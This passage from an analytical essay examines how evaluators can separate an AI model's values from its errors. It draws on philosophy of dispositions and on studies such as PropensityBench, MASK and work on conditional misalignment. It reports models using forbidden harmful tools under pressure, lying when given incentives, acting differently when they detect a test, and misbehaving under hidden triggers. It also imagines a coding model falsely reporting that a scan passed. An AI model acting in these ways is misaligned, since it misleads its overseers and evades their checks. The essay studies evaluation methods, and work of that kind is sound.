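Elicitation shows how the model behaves under more interventions than the original test did. The reminder rules out the hypothesis that the model skips the check in those ten situations whatever anyone tells it. Other interventions would help to separate the two remaining explanations. The evaluator could shorten the tasks instead of adding a reminder, which should reduce inattention without giving the model a new instruction to follow. The evaluator could also put a request to skip the check in the task itself. A model that values the check for its own sake should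 at least hesitate, whereas one that values following requests should comply.

Suppose the omissions disappear when the tasks are short. This counts against the simple version of the instruction-following explanation. But someone could reply that the model weighs the check against the effort of finishing a long task, and a short task leaves more effort to spare. The evaluator could test that too, perhaps by making the scan faster. Each result rules out the combinations of planner and reward function that predicted something else. But the theorem still applies to the longer record, so for every possible set of values, some planner fits that record. The tests narrow down the model's values only if the evaluator has already limited which planners to consider.

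Real evaluators also know far less about a model's behaviour than the theorem assumes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that can respond to signs of being tested. A finite set of tests then identifies only a class of models that behave alike under those tests and may behave differently elsewhere. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This uncertainty concerns behaviour nobody has seen, so a wider range of tests could reduce it. The uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would remain even if the evaluator had seen all of the model's behaviour.

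### Assuming that agents are roughly rational

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them, and hope that a few will be enough to tell goals from mistakes.

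Shah and colleagues tested some candidate assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had known biases, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves the same in every task as one that minimises the negative of that reward. So they also either assumed that the agent was close to optimal or used information about its true rewards in some of the tasks. Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used to imitate its planning introduced inaccuracies that outweighed the benefit.

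Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference about their goals. They also found that an irrational person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one, if their biases are modelled correctly. For example, an evaluator who knew that the coding model tends to lose track of instructions in long tasks would learn a lot from an omission in a short one.

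Tasks with known goals are the most promising of these approaches for evaluators. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about their chances of winning a point with different serves. The inference relies on the reasonable assumption that the players want to win. An evaluator could try something similar with a step that the coding model almost certainly aims to complete, such as saving the file it has just written. If the model also forgets to save in 10% of equally long tasks, forgetfulness is a good explanation of the missing checks. If it forgets only once in 1,000 tasks, that explanation looks much less likely. The comparison assumes that the two steps are equally easy to forget, which the evaluator would need to test with other steps.

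Abels and colleagues show how these assumptions work in a study where versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen played three games in which a player's own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with an environmental benefit. Their starting assumptions favour consistent pursuit of the model's preferences, so they infer lapses and other failings only as far as the choices support them. For the coding model, such a starting point would favour "values the check, with exceptions" over "values the check, but slips". But Abels and colleagues allow only a few kinds of preference, such as concern for the partner or for the environment. They have no way to express "except in those ten situations", so an exception of that kind would have to be counted as error. The verdict therefore depends on which values the researchers let the model have, as well as on how rational they assume it to be.

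One of their results could reflect either error or a difference in value. They instructed the models to care only about the environment. The estimated weight on the environment, out of a maximum of 1, averaged 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss but only 0.423 in one about using a shared resource. In the second game, the models may have adopted the goal but pursued it badly, so that errors lowered the estimate, or they may not have fully adopted it. Which explanation seems more likely depends on whether one trusts the instruction or the estimate as a guide to what the models valued.

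It is still worth assuming that the model is roughly rational, since this rules out the perfect minimiser, though no sensible evaluator believed in that account. But both serious accounts of the ten omissions describe a roughly rational model. To choose between them, the evaluator needs evidence for a more specific assumption about how forgetful such models are, or how likely they are to value the check but allow exceptions.

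### Looking inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that an agent's inner workings may reveal its goal when its action does not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her call is the same either way, but someone who could read her calculation would know which goal she had. This only works if the part labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the parts of a brain or a neural network don't come labelled.

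In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of separation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers trained simple predictors, known as probes, to read the model's position and other facts from its internal activity, and used its moves to infer which positions it preferred. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. These look like failures to act on what the model knew. On average, the model's moves also fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after it had reasoned than before, even though the probes could by then read its position less precisely.

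The method supports the idea that a model can have the relevant information and fail to use it, which is the slip explanation for the missing checks. It doesn't yet provide an independent measure of values. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's preferences from its behaviour by assuming that it tends to choose moves towards positions it prefers, which is also a rationality assumption. In positions not used for fitting, where the model had four moves to choose from, the estimated preferences correctly predicted only 45% of its moves, and 29% when it had to move without reasoning first.

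A model also may not use the information that researchers can read from its internal activity. Okcu and colleagues could predict from this activity how decided a model was about its next move. But when they pushed the activity towards a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Adding a sentence to the model's written reasoning was far more effective. They conclude that their measures don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. For the coding model, finding a representation of the safety instruction during an omission would make ignorance less likely, but it wouldn't show whether the model disregarded the instruction or failed to act on it.

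### Knowing how developers trained the model

A developer has a record of a model's training, and nobody has a comparable record for a human being. If training rewarded speed and never penalised a missing scan, it is more plausible that the model gives the scan little weight. Having very few long tasks in training would make it more plausible that the model loses track of instructions during such tasks. Either fact could reasonably change an evaluator's explanation of the ten omissions, though both could be true of the same model.

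The training record doesn't directly reveal the model's values, because a system need not value what it was selected or rewarded for. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about evolution. Some researchers have proposed treating human biases as good strategies for our ancestors' environments. Inferring what people want this way requires assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann think is certainly false. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for producing scan reports might end up with one that values security, one that values reports, or one that has only acquired a habit. Training data can make some of these outcomes more likely than others, and further tests can distinguish some of them, for example by offering the model a way to produce a report without a scan.

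### Is prediction enough?

An evaluator could also refuse to choose a split between values and errors. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already knows what the agent will do in every situation, so splitting the policy this way wouldn't improve any predictions. There may also be no right split. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many attributions of beliefs and goals might predict a system's behaviour equally well, with no "ground truth" about which it really has.

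I think it is reasonable to leave open how much is error and how much is value if the model will keep doing the same kind of work as in the test, but this is less satisfactory when the evaluator has to extrapolate to new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well observed behaviour can predict what an AI system will do in new situations. They make the generous assumptions that the system always picks what it expects to work best and that observers know what it is trying to achieve. In one of their examples, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients, then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two explanations of the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but they favour opposite treatments. Observers cannot tell which explanation the AI has adopted,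 so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can prove that the AI will avoid certain actions, which may be enough for a safety decision.

The split between error and value also matters when developers change the model. Suppose the next version is much better at keeping track of instructions in long tasks. If the ten omissions were slips, they should become rare. If the model values the check but makes exceptions, the new version may make the same exceptions more reliably. The same 90% rate therefore supports two different forecasts for more competent models. The developer can test these forecasts by building the new version and counting its omissions, provided that the extra training hasn't also changed what the model values.

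## Under which conditions does behaviour show what a model values?

Evaluators judge a model's capability by the best result they can get from it. Suppose the coding model runs the safety check in 90% of ordinary tasks, in every task that includes a reminder, and in 60% of the tasks that a user marks as urgent. The result with the reminder shows that the model can run the check, and the two lower figures don't change that. Its propensity is harder to state, because all three figures describe what it tends to do. Reporting only the best figure would make almost every model look good, and reporting only the worst would make almost every model look bad, since evaluators can usually find some prompt that produces either kind of behaviour.

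Someone therefore has to choose the conditions under which behaviour counts as evidence of a model's values. Philosophers who explain meaning by dispositions have the same problem, because a person who answers 125 to "68 + 57" when rested may give another answer when drunk. Their proposals are about the meaning of words, so applying them to a model's values is an inference, but evaluators use the same strategies when they decide which behaviour to disregard.

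### Masked dispositions

One proposal is that the right disposition is present all along but something stops it from showing. A poison is disposed to kill, but an antidote taken in time prevents the death without changing the poison. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask. A fink instead removes the disposition when the test begins. An imaginary example is a live wire that stops conducting as soon as a conductor touches it. Both cases are counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, because the object has the disposition but would not respond as the analysis requires.

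Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, defend the view that people's dispositions explain what it is to follow a rule. On a defence based on masks, Saul is disposed to give the sum of 187 and 23, but his forgetfulness masks the disposition. On this defence, the coding model is also disposed to run the check on every task, but the length of some tasks masks the disposition, and a reminder removes the mask.

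Handfield and Bird reply that at least some of the interfering factors, such as Saul's forgetfulness, are always fairly permanent parts of the person, so the person doesn't have a straightforward disposition to follow the rule. The objection applies at least as well to a model, since its tendencies to follow instructions and to lose track of them come from the same parameters.

A defender could answer that an internal obstacle may still be separate from the tendency it blocks. If a manufacturer sold a poison and its antidote in one capsule, nobody who swallowed it would die, but a chemist could separate the two and show that one was poisonous. Research on a model's inner workings would need to determine whether its tendencies can be separated in this way.

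Even then, it can be unclear which disposition is masked. The coding model may be disposed to run the check, with long tasks masking that disposition, or disposed to skip the check in long tasks, with the reminder masking that disposition. To tell which, an evaluator has to know whether the reminder removes interference or supplies a motive.

A quiet room removes interference no matter which function someone is calculating. A prompt that names the scan is not neutral in this way, and a warning that the company will lose customers if passwords leak gives the model a motive to run it. A better prompt would ask the model to list its standing instructions before it submits its work. The evaluator could test whether this prompt is neutral by also using it when the standing instruction is to skip the scan. If the prompt only reduces distraction, the model should then skip the scan more reliably.

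### Warren's standard conditions

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) tries to specify the circumstances that count without mentioning what the person means. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out its three conditions:

1. The situation is normal, which means that nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with their general cognitive functioning.
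2. The disposition is general, which means that the person responds in this way in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain kind.
3. The answer is stable, which means that the share of other answers approaches zero as the person makes more independent attempts.

A person means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, they have a general disposition to answer stably with the sum. If someone forgets to carry in the 17th step of a long calculation, Warren counts this as a mistake because in normal situations they would stably carry at that step.

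The word "interfering" might seem to assume what the account is supposed to explain. Warren responds by defining normal circumstances historically, as those in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Human beings evolved in air that contains oxygen, so a lack of oxygen, rather than its presence, counts as interfering with their thinking.

Guardo also describes Warren's answer to the finitude problem. A person who could never finish a very long addition may still be disposed to get each column right. Warren calls this set of linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum.

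On this account, Saul's lapse is an error if he nearly always carries when he repeats the sum in normal conditions. Smith, who regularly fails to carry, doesn't mean addition unless something abnormal explains her habit. For the coding model, the account suggests repeating each of the three remaining tasks many more times. If the model runs the scan in 98 of 100 repetitions, the original omission was a slip. If it always omits the scan in normal conditions, the omission reflects what it values. This gives the evaluator a definite procedure, but it implies that a model cannot be consistently careless about one kind of task.

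The stability condition needs some adjustment. If the model has a fixed 10% chance of omitting the scan, the share of omissions will stay near 10% however often the evaluator repeats the task. Taken strictly, the condition implies that the model has no settled disposition to include the scan or to omit it. Guardo summarises a stable answer as one that survives checking and rechecking, which suggests a better test. The evaluator could return the finished work several times and ask the model to check it, without mentioning the scan. An omission that the model corrects on review looks more like a slip than one it leaves in place each time.

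What counts as normal for a model is less clear. Training is the nearest equivalent to Warren's history, and the developer has records of it. If the three tasks are much longer than anything in training, the evaluator could treat their length as interference. But training covers many kinds of situation, and a model may have learned to behave differently in each.

### Mistakes in standard conditions

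Boghossian argued in 1989 that nobody could list a finite set of conditions that rules out every error without assuming the meaning in question. The name people give an animal depends partly on their other beliefs. As Berg explains, someone may see a horse and call it a cow because they have the wrong idea of what cows look like. Better light and more sleep wouldn't correct that mistake. The conditions would have to exclude every false belief that could lead to a mistake about cows, and identifying those beliefs requires knowing that the person means cow by "cow".

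Evaluators meet this difficulty when they require a model to be well informed before they treat its behaviour as evidence of its values, because the information it needs depends on what it is aiming at. The coding model needs to know which files contain passwords if it cares about security, and how long the scan takes if it cares about speed. An evaluator who tells it only which files contain passwords has assumed that it cares about security.

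Warren accepts that "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net", so a person can still make mistakes in normal situations. Berg thinks this concession is fatal, because the error problem returns within normal situations. Warren needs a standard independent of what a person is disposed to do in those situations to call any of it a mistake.

Berg also offers several counterexamples, three of which bear on evaluation.

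The first concerns someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", even on a clear day. Warren's account implies that this person means "elm or beech" by "elm". Yet the person may know that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" applies to only one of them. A dispositionalist could reply that the person is also disposed to defer to experts, and that this disposition overrides the faulty one. Berg objects that the standard of correctness then lies outside the person. This matters less for an evaluator, because a model may value doing what its developer wants. If the coding model skips settings files and then accepts a correction, that is some evidence that it was trying to follow the instruction all along. The evaluator should also offer a false correction, since a model that agrees with everything would accept both.

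In another case, a person usually uses "bank" for financial institutions and occasionally for the side of a river. The rare uses look like mistakes if all uses belong to one class. The condition of generality therefore depends on which situations belong together. The coding model may run the scan on 95% of all changes but never on changes to settings files. Its omissions look like slips if the class is all changes, but like a policy if the class is changes to settings files.

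The remaining counterexample targets stability. Imagine a function that gives the quus answer on prime-numbered attempts and agrees with addition on all others. Someone who always adds conflicts with this function only on the prime-numbered attempts. Because primes become rarer as numbers grow, the share of conflicting answers approaches zero, and the function also passes Warren's test. Guardo makes a similar point about time in a later paper. A disposition that doesn't refer to time has too little structure to rule out such functions, but writing the time into the disposition begs the question. Evaluators needn't worry about prime numbers, but a record of past tests also fits a model that will behave differently from some later date.

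### Why should those dispositions count?

In the privilege argument, Guardo supposes that Warren's conditions do pick out dispositions that match addition, then asks why these dispositions, and not others that the same person has, determine what "+" means. A person can be disposed to grant a favour if asked politely and, at the same time, disposed to refuse it if asked rudely. Similarly, the coding model is now disposed to run the check after a reminder and to skip it more often when a task is urgent.

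Guardo considers three ways to justify the choice. One is that the chosen dispositions are the ones that give the right answers. This is circular, because 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 only if "+" means addition, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain. An evaluator who discounts the urgent tasks because the model "really" values security makes the same mistake, by assuming the value that the model's behaviour was supposed to show.

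Another answer appeals to ideal conditions. Suppose the ideal person lives long enough to finish any sum and has extra brain matter to handle it. Guardo compares this to calling a diamond cup fragile because it would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass. An ideal that adds only a longer life, paper and pencils leaves the person's brain as it is, but some people would still make incorrigible mistakes. Choosing one ideal over the other because it yields addition would again be circular. The cup comparison is useful to evaluators because prompting shows a disposition the model already has, while fine-tuning may create a new one.

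Very long sums pose a further problem for the appeal to standard conditions. Guardo argues that treating a composite disposition as a disposition to give the sum is like confusing a pile of bricks with a house. The person has the parts of the relevant disposition but has never put them together, and may even be disposed to give a wrong answer when faced with a long sum. Likewise, the coding model might recognise which changes need a scan, operate the scanner and read its report in separate tests, yet regularly omit the scan in a full day's work. The separate tests are good evidence of its skills but poor evidence that it tends to run the scan in long tasks.

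Guardo argues that people also demand this kind of justification from other theories, so dispositionalists cannot complain that they are being singled out. For example, neuroscientists who claim that general knowledge is located in certain parts of the brain support the claim with brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage. Warren, by contrast, has shown at most that his conditions would give sensible results if they did determine meaning.

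Evaluators can partly answer the privilege argument. Guardo asks what makes it true that a word means one thing, but an evaluator usually wants evidence about a model, and some conditions can provide better evidence than others. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils are honest learns more from an unsupervised exam, because fear of punishment could explain why they don't cheat when someone is watching. The teacher can rely on this evidence without claiming that honesty consists in what pupils do when they are alone.

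This makes the choice among settings depend on the question:

- The default setting, with no special instructions, is easy to reproduce and useful for comparing models. But an empty instruction is still one condition among many, and few customers may use the model that way.
- The deployed setting is best for forecasts. If 80% of a customer's tasks are ordinary, 5% include a reminder and 15% are urgent, the coding model will run the check about 86% of the time. For a customer with equal numbers of ordinary and urgent tasks, the figure is 75%, although the model is the same.
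- The pressured setting helps to show how much weight the model gives to the check, because running it costs something. Extreme pressure is less informative. A model that skips a scan to restore a hospital's records in an emergency may still care about security.

None of these settings reveals what the model "really" values better than the others. Evaluators should therefore report a propensity together with the conditions in which they measured it, and explain any further inference about values.

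### When the context changes the verdict

The choice of setting can determine whether a model appears safe. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning users could also make it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three ways to prevent it: mixing the bad training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

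The researchers asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the training data. Other language models judged whether the answers were misaligned.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmless recipes with 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions with a sea or fish theme |
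| GPT-4o, harmless chats with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 harmless chats | Close to 0% | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for legitimate purposes | Close to 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned teaching materials |

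None of these cues is a request for anything harmful. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions about teaching materials, so the wording alone did not give the models a motive for such answers. It led to them only in models with a particular training history.

Some of the cues would be hard to guess. In one inoculation experiment, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any such instruction at test time, most inoculated models rarely or never said their name was Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models said so almost every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in some models. An evaluator therefore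 can't assume that a prompt is neutral because it looks neutral, and should also test the prompt on comparison models.

Standard conditions are hard to identify in these cases. One could say that the models have good values and the coding format interferes, or that they have bad values which ordinary conversation hides. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something close to the second view when they write that mixing can "hide, rather than remove" the misalignment. But they also suggest that models learn "conditional personas", in which case neither kind of behaviour has to be the real one. Warren's appeal to history doesn't settle the question, because both the chats and the coding format resemble what the models saw in training.

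Evidence from inside models is mixed as well. Dubiński and colleagues cite research that found distinct internal representations for narrow and broad misalignment, which would make the tendencies more like the capsule's separable contents. But they also cite a study of models that switch language in response to a trigger, where the trigger used parts of the network that normally handle language.

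The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often current assistants behave this way. The experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on models that are now old, without reinforcement learning, and the effects varied. The cue about teaching materials produced only 0.3% misaligned answers from GPT-4o. In another experiment, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on full reasoning as well as answers cut the rate under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%.

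But Dubiński and colleagues point to a more realistic case. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then received safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chats. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. An evaluator who questioned the coding model only in conversation could miss this kind of problem.

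### When the model recognises a test

A test can also act as a cue. Santos-Grueiro trained a Llama model to respond to signs of an evaluation, which shows that this is possible but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

If the coding model runs the scan more often when it recognises a test, it may be trying to avoid correction, or it may be using signs of a test to infer which standard applies. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could state in every version of the task that the scan is compulsory and vary only the signs of a test. If the model still runs the scan less often when those signs are absent, uncertainty about the standard is a less plausible explanation.

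### Are a model's dispositions stable enough?

If behaviour varies this much with context, a model may not have values that persist across contexts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but think the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive. On interpretationism, an influential theory, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, given its beliefs. If a small change in wording changes what a model does, it is hard to interpret its different actions as ways of pursuing the same goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires.

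They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation produces a different agent. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that the same model wrote yesterday. An evaluator who accepts this reply can still ask what the coding model values in a given task, but should not expect the answer to hold for the next task.

The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behaviour. This could explain why the coding model runs the check after a reminder and skips it when the user is in a hurry. It explains the fish experiment less convincingly, because there is no obvious reason why dangerous advice would please people more when they ask about a fishing trip.

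According to Goldstein and Levinstein, coding agents provide some of the best evidence that AI models have desires. These agents divide a large task into parts, write plans, run tests and try again when something fails. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and an agent that begins each session without memories has no lasting set of beliefs. Training, standing instructions and user requests may also give an agent a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether models' strategies in games stay coherent when the prompts change.

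Stable values can produce different behaviour in different situations. A person who values punctuality may stop to help at an accident and arrive late. The coding model's rates of 90%, 100% and 60% could likewise reflect one stable ordering, in which the scan matters but an urgent request sometimes outweighs it. Urgency is at least a possible reason to skip a scan. If the rate also fell to 60% when the user asked for the answer as a Python string, it would be much harder to explain the change by anything the model values.

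## Can experiments measure tendencies apart from ability?

Even when an evaluator fixes the conditions, a measured rate can reflect skill as well as inclination. The coding model runs the safety check in only 60% of urgent tasks, perhaps because it gives security less weight when a user is in a hurry. But users may also mark the hardest jobs as urgent, and the model may miss some of those checks because it can't find the files. Researchers have tried four ways to keep ability from distorting the result. For the coding model, they would look like this:

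| Design | What the evaluator would do | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the ability | Provide a scanner that needs only one command, and a forbidden way to submit without a scan | The model can use both, and would behave the same way if the skill were its own |
| Establish belief first | Ask neutrally whether the scan has run, then compare the answer with what the model tells a customer | The neutral answer shows what the model believed when it wrote to the customer |
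| Fit a curve | Pose many easy choices between security and speed, and estimate the tendency that best explains the answers | One number describes the tendency, and ability doesn't limit the answers |
| Split the errors | Repeat every task many times and separate consistent omissions from erratic ones | Consistent errors are evidence of an aim |

### Supplying the ability

Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model would misuse a skill it lacks. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model a simulated version of the skill. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission). In each scenario the model has a job to do and two tools that, according to its instructions, achieve the same result. One tool is safe, while the other uses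 a dangerous capability, such as forcing its way to a higher level of access to read a server's logs. The instructions forbid the second tool and describe the harm it would do.

Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error showing that the fault lies in the system, not in the call. The model then receives up to twelve messages that increase the pressure, for example with a closer deadline, a larger financial loss or a threat to replace it. Combining the 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. A run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or has received all the messages without using it. The model's score is the share of runs in which it used the harmful tool.

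In a second set of runs, the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. These are the scores for five of the twelve models they tested, with the average for all twelve:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
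| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to explain the violations. When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. The effect of the new name is harder to interpret. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models avoid alarming words without thinking about consequences, a pattern they call shallow alignment. But a model might also lose track of which tool the instructions forbid once the name is no longer a reminder. That slip would produce the same jump from 15.8% to 59.3%.

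The two tools produce the same outcome, but the safe one is harder to use. To call it correctly, a model must first collect information with other tools, whereas the harmful tool, which is forbidden, needs no input. A model might therefore use the harmful tool partly because it is bad at collecting information. The researchers assume that the models can use the tools competently, and they also report a competency score. Anyone comparing two models would need to look at this score as well as the propensity score.

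Ability may also explain some of the differences between subjects. Under full pressure, the average score was 55.5% in cybersecurity and 34.1% in biosecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that training on code may have made the models better at spotting shortcuts in the cybersecurity scenarios. But general ability explains little of the variation between models. The correlation between safety and a widely used measure of overall quality was only about 0.10.

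The scoring rule makes rare behaviour look common. If a model had a 5% chance of a careless call at each of the 13 stages, one without pressure and twelve with it, it would use the harmful tool in about 49% of runs. The researchers have some evidence that carelessness isn't the explanation, because in several models most of the harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, including over 90% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o also gave up early at about half of the stages, which moved it straight to the next message and left it few chances to make a harmful call at any other point.

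Because the safe tool is always broken, even the scores without pressure measure how willing a model is to break a rule when the permitted route fails. This is useful to know about an agent whose tools often fail, but it isn't the same as a preference for the harmful route when both routes work. A control test could offer two permitted tools, one broken and one working, to see how quickly each model gives up on a broken tool when no rule is at stake.

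A larger problem is that a model with a simulated skill may differ from a model that has learned it. Training a model to attack computer networks could also change how willing it is to attack them, in which case acquiring the skill would act as a fink. The design is therefore better at predicting what happens when an existing agent receives a powerful new tool than when a developer trains a more capable successor. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

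### Establishing what the model believes

A false statement may be a mistake or a lie, and many tests of truthfulness don't distinguish the two. A model that knows more usually scores higher on such a test, even if it is no more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes before judging what it says. They define lying as making a statement one believes to be false with the intent that someone else accept it as true.

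Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check. The test has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. In separate conversations, the testers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports, and a program compares them.

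The model has lied if what it says under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, and it is inaccurate if those neutral answers are false. If the neutral answers are inconsistent with each other, the testers record that the model has no belief about the matter, and nothing it says then counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the best-known ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

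The second correlation partly reflects ability, because a model can lie only about things it has beliefs about. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and was explicitly honest in 13.9%. In the other 73%, it was evasive or had no consistent belief. Without those cases, 49% of its answers were lies, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This calculation is also unfair, because evasion is a way to avoid lying, but it reverses the ranking.

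Ren and colleagues correct for this better by removing only the cases where the model had no belief. This weakened the negative relationship between computing power and honesty. The relationship disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The results therefore support the claim that larger models were no more honest, but not a confident claim that they were less honest.

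The design assumes that the model's neutral answers show what it believed under pressure. To protect this assumption, the researchers left out prompts that mention new evidence, since these might change the model's mind. But for one of the six types of prompt, they don't ask about beliefs at all. In these cases the system prompt gives the model the relevant facts privately, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also explains. A model that overlooked one of those facts and stated the opposite by mistake would presumably count as lying.

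The testers also don't check intent directly, but try to build it into the scenarios by choosing realistic situations in which someone could use the model's answer to mislead people. To test the results, they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt designed to take it out of the role it had been playing. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise its false statements as false. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a model could notice that an answer was wrong only when rereading it.

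To test whether lying is related to preferences, Ren and colleagues used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how strongly each model preferred honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honest acts lied less. The correlation was about −0.5 even when the researchers included cases where the model had no belief. The choices involved none of the benchmark's pressure prompts, so they are at least partly independent evidence about what the models value. But a correlation across models doesn't show that any particular lie expressed a value.

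The same method would help with one kind of misconduct by the coding model. Suppose it submits a change with the note "scan passed" when no scan has run. An evaluator could open several copies of the session at that point and neutrally ask each one whether the scan has run. If the model consistently says yes, the note was probably an honest mistake, but if it consistently says no, the note contradicts its belief. The answers wouldn't explain why the model didn't run the scan, because it could truthfully say no whether it had forgotten the scan or decided against it.

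### Fitting a curve to a tendency

Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. In one common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

*P = s(a(θ − b)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases. *s* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and more ability always raises that chance.

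More of a tendency doesn't always help. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. To choose the best option, a model's aversion to risk has to lie within a certain interval, from a lower limit *bₗ* to an upper limit *bᵤ*. The researchers therefore multiply two logistic curves, one that falls when the tendency is too weak and one that falls when it is too strong:

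*P = A × s(a′(θ − bₗ)) × s(a′(bᵤ − θ))*

*a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / s(a′r)²*

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and *r* is half the width of the interval. The factor *A* makes success certain in the middle of the interval. The adjusted slope *a′* is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success at either limit close to 50%. If the upper limit is infinite, a stronger tendency never lowers the chance of success, and the formula reduces to the ability curve.

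Take a question with an interval from −1 to 1 and *a* = 1. Half the width is 1, so *a′* = 1 + e − 1, or about 2.72. Since *s*(2.72) is about 0.938, *A* is 1/0.938², or about 1.136. The formula then gives:

- At θ = 0, in the middle, *P* = 1.136 × 0.938 × 0.938 = 1.
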